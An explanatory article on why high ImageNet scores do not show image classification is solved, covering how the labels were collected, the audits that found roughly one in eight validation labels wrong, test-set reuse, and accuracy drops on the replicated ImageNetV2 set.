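# Why a high benchmark score does not show that a task is solved, and how image classification could be specified instead

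## What is the difference between a task and a benchmark?

Image classification is the problem of naming what a photograph shows. A program takes an image and returns a label, such as "whippet" or "acoustic guitar". The best programs are neural networks, which learn to match images with labels from many labelled examples. Researchers compare these programs, which they call models, by running them on a fixed set of images that someone has already labelled. The images, their labels and a scoring rule together make a benchmark. The best-known benchmark in computer vision is ImageNet.

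A benchmark score measures how well a model did on one collection of images. People who build or buy a classifier usually care about a task, which is a job such as sorting a newspaper's photo archive or telling a walker which mushrooms to avoid. A model can get a high benchmark score without being able to do that job.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarks to a funding problem. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. AI researchers of the period made many such promises and fell far short of them, and DARPA, the US military research agency funding the work, had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, in which all competitors build on the same public data and a referee scores their entries on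 examples they have not seen. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) points out that the framework began with speech recognition and machine translation, narrow practical jobs where anyone could ask whether the test resembled the job. The paper objects that researchers came to treat ImageNet as a measure of general visual ability, though no finite set of pictures can be one.

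### Descriptions and examples

In *Targeting the Benchmark*, the computational linguist Schlangen (2020) defines a task as a mapping from inputs to outputs that conforms to a description. This description, which he calls intensional, is usually informal and uses words it does not define, such as "translation". A dataset specifies the task extensionally, by listing examples of the mapping. Schlangen was writing about language, but Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) extend his terms to the rest of machine learning, including images, in *Data and its (dis)contents*.

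In the notation of Schlangen (2019), in *Language Tasks and Language Games*, a dataset is a finite set of pairs

$$\{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)\}$$

with the assumption that each $y_i$ is what the task's mapping gives for $x_i$. For ImageNet the $x_i$ are photographs and the $y_i$ are labels. The list of $y_i$ is the answer key.

A mapping gives each input exactly one right output, which is too strict for photographs. If a picture shows a schnauzer sitting under a street sign, "schnauzer" and "street sign" are both acceptable labels. Treating the task as a relation between inputs and acceptable outputs is safer, because it allows an image to have several labels. The answer key then records only one of them.

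Schlangen distinguishes between verifying a dataset and validating it. Verifying means checking that each recorded answer is correct according to the task's description. Validating means arguing that the examples represent the task well, and there is no settled procedure for doing this. He gives the example of a set of giraffe photographs with accurate captions. The set would pass verification but represent the task of describing images poorly, though it might be adequate for the task of describing giraffes.

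### How ImageNet came about

ImageNet contains over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, and the benchmark uses part of it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts that the annual ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge began in 2010 with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million images, and that every group trained on the same data and took the same test. Besides the training images, the benchmark has 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class, and most scores in research papers are measured on those.

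The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. The organisers drew them mostly at random from a pool of over 5,000, then added 90 dog-breed classes to make the contest harder.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's pictures got their labels. For each class, ImageNet's creators typed its WordNet synonyms into several image search engines, both alone and with the name of the parent category added ("whippet" and "whippet dog"), and repeated the search in several languages. Every picture that came back for "whippet" had "whippet" as its proposed label before anyone looked at it.

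Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, then saw a description of one class and a grid of candidate images, and selected every image that contained an object of that class. They were told to ignore clutter and other objects. An image entered the dataset if a convincing majority selected it.

The workers answered the question "does this picture contain a whippet?", whereas the task is to answer "what does this picture show?" by choosing from 1,000 classes. The workers did not know what the other 999 classes were. A worker who knows little about dogs will accept a picture of a similar breed, and Tsipras and colleagues remark that no one can expect non-experts to tell apart ImageNet's 24 kinds of terrier. The procedure was a sensible way to label a million pictures on a budget, but the labels answer a slightly different question from the one the task poses, and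 researchers have been counting the errors in them ever since.

### Top-1 accuracy

A benchmark also needs a metric, a rule that turns a model's answers into one number. The usual metric for ImageNet is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first answer matches the answer key. For a model $f$ and $n$ test images,

$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

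where the bracketed term is 1 if the two labels are the same and 0 if they differ. Here are five invented images.

| What the image shows | Answer key | Model's first answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whippet on a lawn | whippet | whippet | 1 |
| A guitar on a stand | acoustic guitar | acoustic guitar | 1 |
| A teapot beside a cup | teapot | cup | 0 |
| A small grey schnauzer | miniature schnauzer | standard schnauzer | 0 |
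| A village church | church | church | 1 |

The sum is 3, so the top-1 accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. The formula gives the two zeros the same weight, even though only one is a real mistake. The third picture contains a cup, so "cup" is an acceptable answer that differs from the recorded one, while the fourth answer gets the breed wrong.

The contest used a more lenient metric, top-5 error. A model may give five labels for each image, and it fails only if the recorded label is not among them. This reduces the teapot problem, but it also lets a model give up to four wrong labels without penalty. In a hypothetical example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, a model gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer by answering "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan".

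Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for reading such a score as an estimate of how the model would do on fresh images: the model must be independent of the test images, the images must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. Here 50,000 images are enough, since with a score near 91% the 95% margin of error is about a quarter of a percentage point either way. But the estimate applies only to the population of images that ImageNet's search queries and majority votes would continue to produce.

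### Where scores stand, and the claim to beat humans

The winning top-5 error in the contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification event. Top-1 accuracy is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026). They tested ten current models on the validation images that show at least one ImageNet class. The strongest, a supervised model called EVA-02, matched the original labels on 91.3% of these images. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts text and images, matched them on 72.5%.

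The claim that machines classify images better than people dates from February 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, compared with a human figure of 5.1%. Textbooks often credit a later network, ResNet, with being the first to beat the human figure. The paper added that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, but this caveat is less well known than the paper's title, which contains the words "surpassing human-level performance".

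The human error rate of 5.1% came from one person, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. He was the better of two annotators who practised on a few hundred images and then labelled test images for the ImageNet organisers' comparison in 2014. He labelled 1,500 images, and writes that the job involved learning a lot about dog breeds. The margin of error on a sample that size is about 1.1 percentage points. The gap between him and the 2015 model was 0.16 points, or two or three images out of 1,500.

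Human error rates on ImageNet vary with who is tested. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people without training tried the same exercise and had top-5 errors between 11% and 26%. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) spent a year on the exercise. They first collected all the acceptable labels for 40,000 images, with a 400-page guide and help from a dog-show judge, and then tested five trained people on the full set of classes. Scored against these labels, the five did 3% to 9% better than the models of early 2015. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five, and people still did better than those models on the 590 classes that are objects rather than animals or other living things.

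Models have improved since 2020, so these results are not evidence that people outperform them today. They do show that "human level" in 2015 meant one man's score under one scoring rule, and that his score depended on how well he remembered dog breeds. Hardt (2025) warns in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that test scores are most deceptive when used to compare people with machines.

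### Specification and property

Some tasks need no answer key. Take sorting a list of numbers. For an input list $a$, an output list $b$ is acceptable if it has two properties:

- the numbers in $b$ never decrease: $b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_n$;
- every number occurs in $b$ exactly as often as it occurs in $a$.

These two lines are a specification, a statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, independent of any particular program or model. Each requirement in a specification is a property, which a given program either meets or fails. Both properties are necessary here. A program that returns 1, 2, 3 for every input always gives an ordered list, but usually with the wrong numbers. A program that returns its input unchanged keeps the right numbers but usually leaves them out of order. Together, the two properties determine the correct output for every list, including lists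 no one has written down yet.

Now suppose that someone instead tests sorting programs with a benchmark of 50,000 lists and their sorted versions, where every number happens to have two digits. A program that compares numbers as if they were words in a dictionary scores 100%, because dictionary order and numerical order are the same for two-digit numbers. But given 9 and 10, it puts 10 first, because "1" comes before "9". No list in the benchmark would reveal this fault. Checking the output against the specification shows that it is wrong, even if nobody has prepared the correct answer. The specification also allows a stronger check, which is to prove mathematically that a program sorts every list correctly.

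Nobody has written a pair of lines like these for "whippet" that a computer could apply to an image, because the class itself is hard to define. ImageNet's creators used examples instead, since those were what they could get.

### From a score to a solved task

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from a score to a larger conclusion as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$. A measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$, and one failed assumption can invalidate the inference even if all the others hold. Benchmark makers often leave these assumptions out. Only 53.4% of the language-model benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) come with any justification that they validly measure what they are meant to. Four conditions have to hold for a score of 91% on ImageNet to support the conclusion that a model has solved a task of naming what photographs show.

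The answer key must be right, because a score measures how often the model agrees with it. Where the key is wrong, the model loses a point for answering correctly and gains one for making the same mistake as the key.

The test images must also represent the images the model will be used on. ImageNet contains pictures that a search engine returned for the name of a class and that most workers recognised as that class. A blurred phone picture of a mushroom, taken by a walker who doesn't know its name, has not been selected in this way.

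A model's reasons for its answers must also hold where people use it. Schlangen imagines a set of pictures and statements in which the true statements are exactly those that mention giraffes. A model could get every one right by looking for the word "giraffe" and ignoring the pictures. Such shortcuts would not lower the average score if the images in use always matched the test images perfectly, but they matter because the match is never perfect and the world changes.

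Finally, the people who rely on the model must be able to tolerate its remaining errors. A model with 91% accuracy mislabels nine images in every hundred, which may well be acceptable in a picture library but could be dangerous in a mushroom guide. ImageNet's classes include the gyromitra, which is poisonous, and the hen-of-the-woods, which is edible. Confusing the two lowers top-1 accuracy no more than calling a teapot a cup.

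## Are the benchmark's own answers correct?

About one in eight of ImageNet's validation labels is wrong, by the most thorough count so far. Volkov and colleagues re-examined all 50,000 validation images and released new labels in August 2026 under the name ReImageNet. One picture labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labeled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can hardly distinguish from the viper. The annotators settled that case by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

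Errors like these follow from ImageNet's labelling procedure, in which workers confirmed one proposed label without seeing the alternatives. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the procedure with several candidate labels per image, shown one at a time. For nearly 40% of images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's own. They accepted far fewer labels when they had to choose among the candidates side by side. So when a search engine returned an image for the wrong query, the original vote could easily fail to remove the wrong label.

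### Audits from 2020 to 2022

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used models to generate candidate labels and people to judge them. They chose six models that together produced 97% of the labels that experts found in a sample. They kept ImageNet's label where all six models' predictions matched it. For each of the other 24,889 images, five crowd workers each judged up to eight candidate labels on one screen. Seeing the labels together exposed mistakes that had looked plausible in isolation, such as a feather boa labeled "quill" and a school bus labeled "passenger car".

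The resulting labels, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), allow an image to have several correct answers, and leave 3,163 images with none. Beyer and colleagues scored ImageNet's own labels against ReaL as if they were a model's answers, and the labels got 90.0%. Two models of the time, BiT-L and Noisy Student, got 90.5%, so they agreed with the human raters slightly more often than ImageNet's labels did. BiT-L was one of the six models used to suggest labels for ReaL, which may have helped it, but Noisy Student was not one of the six.

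Tsipras and colleagues sampled 10,000 images and found that 2,156 contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of those, most annotators thought the main object was not the one the label named.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag 5,440 validation images whose recorded labels looked unlikely given the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard neural network. Crowd workers confirmed 2,916 of these as errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. Experts then checked a sample of the unflagged images and found fault with 16% of them, which raises the estimated error rate to nearly 20%. But in more than half of the images they faulted, the recorded label was correct and so was a second label. Without those images, the experts' figures give an error rate of about 9%.

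The other way to audit an answer key is to start from a model's mistakes. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large 2022 model made on 20,000 images, using the multiple labels that Shankar and colleagues had collected. A panel of five discussed the difficult cases. For example, it accepted "taxi" for a plain yellow car after recognising a bridge in the background, working out the city and looking up what its taxis look like. About 44% of the 676 turned out not to be clear mistakes, because the model was right, the picture was undecidable, or the recorded label was at fault. The old labels had therefore made the model look worse than it was. But the panel rated about 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes as major errors that most people would not make, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

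### The 2026 relabelling

Volkov and colleagues recruited and trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, to create ReImageNet. None was a wildlife expert, so they relied on iNaturalist, a website of expert-checked species photographs. They worked through the classes in 97 groups of related ones, so that the same person handled easily confused classes and nobody had to remember all 1,000. Before labelling a class, they looked through its pictures and wrote a working definition, changing the old one where it did not fit.

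For each image, the annotators drew a box around every object of an ImageNet class that stood out on first viewing. At first they had boxed everything visible, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked. A photograph of a balloon, for example, also contained a minivan and a car wheel that were recognisable only after zooming in. Software suggested boxes and listed 20 likely classes for each picture. In a second pass, still under way when the paper appeared, the annotators saw suggestions from multimodal models (language models that also accept images).

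They found that 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label and 3.8% show no ImageNet class. The wrong labels, about 12% of the total, break down as follows.

| What the image shows | Images | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class | 31,448 | 2,763 |
| Several ImageNet classes | 16,666 | 1,387 |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 1,886 |
| All | 50,000 | 6,036 |

ReImageNet's scoring rule accepts any valid label. Let $V$ be the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class, and let $L_i^*$ be the set of valid labels for image $i$, including duplicates. (ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", for example, and the rule treats them as one.) For a model $f$,

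$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{i \in V} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \in L_i^*].$$

A model now scores 1 if it answers "cup" for a picture of a teapot beside a cup, but it still scores 0 if it calls a miniature schnauzer a standard schnauzer.

Scores under this rule are not comparable with the top-1 accuracies published since 2012. A third of the images now have two or more right answers, so a model can gain points without recognising objects any better. A stricter comparison uses only images that show one class, or crops that contain a single object.

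### What models answer when the key is wrong

Most of the images that show one class had the right original label, but 2,763 had the wrong one. Volkov and colleagues scored the same models on both groups, counting only the corrected label as right.

| Model | Main source of training | Accuracy where original label was right | Accuracy where original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet's labels | 96.9% | 35.6% |
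| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet's labels | 96.0% | 36.3% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Web images with text | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 4 | General text and images | 77.2% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General text and images | 80.9% | 46.1% |

EVA-02 scores 16 points higher than GPT-5.4 on images whose original label was right, but more than 10 points lower on images whose original label was wrong. The models that learned from ImageNet's labels do worst on the mislabeled images.

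One explanation is that these models have learned ImageNet's regular labeling mistakes along with its classes. The training and test labels came from the same searches and votes, so both contain the same kinds of mistakes. A model that learns a regular mistake in training scores higher by repeating it on the test.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that show how often this happens. It uses an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, in which 2,972 images had a wrong original label but did show some ImageNet class. It reports each model's accuracy under the old labels, the new ones, and both at once. By subtraction, EVA-02 gave the old, wrong label on about 60% of the 2,972 images, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did so on just under 40%.

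Models also learn which of several right answers ImageNet uses as its label. Most pictures in the class "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. Beyer and colleagues calculate that a model choosing at random among the right labels would match ImageNet's label on 30% of these pictures. Noisy Student matched it on 71%. Naming the most prominent object does not fully explain such results, because Tsipras and colleagues found that models still matched ImageNet's label much more often than chance on images where people picked a different main object. In their example, people tend to pick the military uniform as the main object in pictures labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, while models answer "pickelhaube".

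The gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 has other explanations. Wrong labels are rarely random, because the picture usually looks like the class named by the label. A model can confuse a sidewinder with a horned viper because the snakes look alike, without having learned any pattern in ImageNet's labeling. Such confusion probably accounts for many of GPT-4o's matches with wrong labels, and for some of EVA-02's.

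The annotators may also have favoured answers suggested by the models that assisted them. Kisel and colleagues had annotators recheck the images whose original labels were wrong, with GPT-4o's answers included among several suggestions whose sources were not named. GPT-4o's accuracy on the rechecked images with a single valid label then rose from 34% to 55%. Some of this increase must come from genuine corrections, but the experiment cannot show how much.

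Two checks suggest that such influence does not explain everything. Volkov and colleagues repeated their comparison with four sets of labels from 2020 and 2021, when no annotator could have seen a multimodal model's suggestions. Where the original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 still beat EVA-02 by 13 points with the labels of Tsipras and colleagues, 7 with ReaL, 3 with those of Shankar and colleagues and 1 with those of Northcutt and colleagues. The last two differences could be due to chance. The other check uses 159 pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert had relabelled. On the 47 with wrong original labels, GPT-4o scored 74% and EVA-02 57%, although EVA-02 was slightly ahead on the rest. The sample is small, and GPT-4o worked from corrected class names, whereas EVA-02 had learned the old classes.

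EVA-02's lead on the correctly labeled images may also be exaggerated. GPT-5.4 answered in its own words, and a second program, which could make mistakes, matched each answer to the nearest class name. On the original labels, GPT-4o scored 76% when Kisel and colleagues gave it the list of 1,000 class names to choose from, and 71% when it answered freely.

There is a strong case that models learn ImageNet's labeling habits when an image has several correct labels, since the image alone doesn't determine which one ImageNet uses. When ImageNet's label is wrong, these habits probably explain part of the gap, but nobody has separated their effect from that of ordinary confusion between similar things.

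### Benchmarks made from failures

When models score too well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one by keeping only the images that models get wrong. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is correct and the label is incorrect, so this method collects mislabeled images as well as hard ones.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026), Guo measured this effect with ReImageNet's labels. Guo left out the 2% of images on which the annotators were unsure and counted 11.1% of the remaining ImageNet labels as wrong. The 66 classifiers in Guo's main analysis, each trained on ImageNet's labels, all missed the same 1,892 images. Of these images, 1,833 have a definite annotation, and 61% of those are mislabelled.

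The calculation behind this is short. Let $\pi$ be the share of all images with a wrong label, $f$ the share of all images that survive the selection, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

Here $\pi$ is 0.111, $\theta$ is 0.61, and $f$ is 1,833 out of 48,912, or 0.0375. Solving for $c$ gives

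$$c = \frac{\theta f}{\pi} = \frac{0.61 \times 0.0375}{0.111} \approx 0.21.$$

So about 21% of the wrongly labelled images end up in the "hard" set. The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives $0.39 \times 0.0375 / 0.889$, or about 1.6%. A wrongly labelled image is therefore more than ten times as likely to end up in the set as a correctly labelled one.

Only some of the remaining 39% are hard images. About 26% of the survivors have a correct label but show several objects, so many of the models may have named another one. Makers of a hard benchmark want correctly labelled pictures of one class that none of the 66 models can name, and just 11% of the survivors fit that description. Stricter selection increases the share of wrong labels, by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of survivors halves.

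This problem affects some published benchmarks more than others. For ImageNet-Hard, researchers kept images that one model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and Guo finds that 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers, even though the benchmark's makers had removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a model got wrong, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. One annotator checked a sample of 200 images and found 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. This is consistent with the idea that human checking after the selection helps, though the annotator could not decide on 60 of the images.

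Some correctly labelled images are still hard to classify. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and kept the 444 whose only label in both ReaL and ReImageNet matches the original. Another 36 models averaged 44% accuracy on these, compared with 79% on the whole validation set.

### How far the audits agree

ReaL and ReImageNet are both careful relabellings of the same images, and by Guo's count they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of them. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because most labels are right according to both. Two unrelated audits that found errors at the same rates as these would agree on about 77%.

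| | Right in ReImageNet | Wrong in ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Right in ReaL | 39,054 | 2,402 |
| Wrong in ReaL | 4,448 | 3,008 |

Of the labels that ReaL or ReImageNet rejects, fewer than a third are rejected by both audits. Some of the disagreement comes from their different methods. ReaL's workers could only accept or reject classes that models had suggested, while ReImageNet's annotators could draw a box around any noticeable object. ReImageNet also gives several labels to 33% of its images, compared with 15% in ReaL.

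Even better annotators could not settle the right label for some pictures. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of people with white cream on their skin. The cream in one is probably body paint, because there seems to be a festival in the background, and in the other it is probably sunscreen, because the woman is on a beach, but either label could fit either picture. The 12% figure is therefore one careful team's estimate under one set of rules. Guo gets 15.7% using ReaL, and the finding about failures still holds, since 69% of the images that all 66 models miss are mislabelled according to ReaL.

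### Do the rankings survive?

Defenders of ImageNet can reply that researchers mainly use it to compare models, and that wrong labels hurt every model about equally. There is good evidence for the second claim. When Northcutt and colleagues removed the errors they had found, the ranking of 34 models was largely unchanged. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, where nearly a third of the labels are wrong, Guo found that correcting them moved none of the top ten of 103 models by more than two places. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 also keep the first two places under ReImageNet.

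Corrections matter more when the models were trained in different ways. Under ReImageNet, EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, falls from third to fifth of the ten models tested, behind two versions of SigLIP 2. GPT-5.4 still trails EVA-02, but by 14 points instead of 19. Beyer and colleagues had already noticed that gains on the original labels came with smaller gains on ReaL. Each extra point went with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

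The largest reversal in rankings appeared when Northcutt and colleagues compared their 34 models on only the mislabelled images that people could correct. NASNet, a large network, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labelling errors more thoroughly. But the reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had used ResNet-50 both to find the suspicious images and to propose the corrected labels. This favours models that behave like ResNet-50, which itself came second on the corrected labels.

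Rankings are stable enough for choosing between two similar classifiers, but they don't show how close the best one is to solving the task. According to ReImageNet, the original label is valid for 91.4% of the images that show an ImageNet class. A classifier that never made a mistake could therefore score at most 91.4% on the original labels, and only if it guessed correctly which object the label names in every image that shows several. EVA-02 already scores 91.3% even though it makes mistakes, and a model could score much higher only by repeating errors in the original labels.

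## Does a high score carry over to other images?

Even with a perfect answer key, a score measures only how a model did on 50,000 particular photographs. Statistics can give some indication of how it would do on others.

Let $\hat{a}$ be a model's accuracy on $n$ test images, and $a$ its accuracy over the whole population that the images came from. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how often the two can differ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

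$$P(|\hat{a} - a| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $\varepsilon$. With 50,000 images,

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.69}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.006.$$

If a model scores 91%, its accuracy over the population is very probably between 90.4% and 91.6%. This margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality and holds for any accuracy. The more common margin of a quarter of a point is narrower because it relies on an approximation and on the score being near 91%.

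Both margins rely on the assumptions that new images are drawn independently from the same source as the test images and that the test set did not guide the model's design. The first assumption fails under distribution shift, which is a difference between the images a model was tested on and the images it is used on. The second has failed on ImageNet for years, because researchers routinely look at test scores when deciding what to try next.

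### Rare errors

Averages say little about rare errors even when both assumptions hold. If a model's error rate is $p$, the chance that it gets $N$ independent images right in a row is $(1-p)^N$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs enough images to push this chance below 5% for $p = 10^{-6}$:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 3{,}000{,}000.$$

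That is three million images without an error. If the model makes one error, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

At the same level of confidence, a mushroom guide that recognises the poisonous gyromitra in all 50 of its ImageNet validation pictures could still miss as many as one gyromitra in 17. Missing all 50 would lower top-1 accuracy by only 0.1 points, which is well within Hoeffding's margin.

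### Reusing the test set

Testing many models on the same images does little harm if all the models existed before anyone saw a score. For $T$ such models, *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the required number of test images as

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that any of the scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$. With 50,000 images and a thousand models, the 95% margin grows only from 0.6 points to about 1.

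The formula no longer applies once earlier scores influence later models. Suppose a test has 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs, and 1,000 programs answer by tossing a coin. Someone who sees the scores can reverse the answers of every program that got less than 50%, then let all 1,000 programs vote on each picture. The vote will score about 79% on this test and 50% on any other pictures. That gap of about 29 points is much larger than the 7 points the formula would allow for 1,001 models fixed in advance.

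A fresh test set for every model would solve the problem, but measuring 100 successive models to within one point would take about four million images in total. ImageNet researchers have kept using the same 50,000 images, and by 2019 they had reported hundreds of results on them, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019).

### A second ImageNet

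To measure how much the old scores overstate accuracy, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took Flickr pictures uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's and showed them in grids of 48 to Mechanical Turk workers, with at least ten workers seeing each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of those workers who accepted it as an example of its class.

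The team also measured the selection frequencies of some of ImageNet's validation images by putting them in the same grids. For each class they then picked ten new images with a similar spread of frequencies, and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand. The resulting 10,000 images are called ImageNetV2.

All the models did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points, but their order hardly changed.

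| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write $S$ for the old test set and $D$ for the population behind it, and $S'$ and $D'$ for the new ones. A model's accuracy $a$ then changes by

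$$a_S - a_{S'} = \underbrace{(a_S - a_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(a_D - a_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(a_{D'} - a_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

Sampling error is at most about one point with 10,000 images. The adaptivity gap is the harm done by reusing the test set. If it were large, later models should have dropped the most, because their designers had more test results to learn from. The opposite happened. The new scores lie close to the line

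$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2 \text{ points},$$

so each point gained on the old images went with slightly more than a point on the new ones. This doesn't rule out the possibility that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.

Evidence from other benchmarks also suggests that reusing test data causes little overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public rankings on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, with final rankings on test data used only once, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Liao, Taori and colleagues list similar findings for several other well-known benchmarks in *Are We Learning Yet?*, but caution that most of this evidence concerns classification.

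Real researchers may do so much less harm than the coin-tossing example suggests for three reasons. They mostly pay attention to whether a new model beats the best previous one, which reveals less about the test set than a full list of scores. Their models also make nearly the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them gives fewer chances of a high score by luck than testing a thousand unrelated models. *The advantages of multiple classes* points to the number of classes as a third reason. A random guess among 1,000 labels is almost always wrong, so its score reveals little about the right answers.

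### Why the new images were harder

That leaves the distribution gap. Recht and colleagues made two other test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, choosing images that more of the workers had accepted. The images in all three sets were correctly labelled.

| How the team chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
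| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing a detail of the selection rule therefore moved the average score by 14 points. That is about equal to the range of scores among the convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and models tuned to match it.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) then showed that the first set had not matched ImageNet after all. A selection frequency based on about ten workers is a noisy measurement. Flickr searches return many poor examples, so a Flickr picture that measures 0.7 is more likely to have a true frequency below 0.7 than above it. ImageNet's pictures had already passed one vote, so the same measurement is less likely to overstate their frequency. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture, the average frequency was 85.2% for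 ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. They estimate that with properly matched frequencies the drop would have been about 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, instead of 11.7.

This correction greatly weakens the claim that models fail on images just like the ones they were tested on. But the harder pictures were still correctly labelled photographs of the right classes, and people who know the classes can label them without trouble. Shankar and colleagues mixed 1,000 images from ImageNet with 1,000 from ImageNetV2 and had their five trained annotators label them, again counting any valid label as correct.

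| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | −8.4 points |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 points |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% | −0.8 points |
| Person with the highest ImageNetV2 score | 96.2% | 96.7% | +0.5 points |

On the new images, all five people scored within a percentage point of their ImageNet accuracy and beat the best model. They had co-written the paper, and three of them had seen the images months earlier while collecting labels. The other two lost only 0.9 and 0.7 points, so memory doesn't explain the result. Later models may have narrowed the gap, but the people's results show that similar accuracy on both sets is possible.

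Larger changes in how people collect images cause larger drops in accuracy. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt studied LAIONet, a version of ImageNet assembled by searching the captions of web images. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on LAIONet than on ImageNet itself. They trace the difference to ImageNet's annotators, who chose pictures by looking at them and so favoured typical, simple views of each class. Choosing pictures by caption alone introduces much less of this bias.

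### The case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the LAIONet paper, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models. His reason is that rankings often hold on other data while scores do not. Someone choosing between two designs needs only the ranking.

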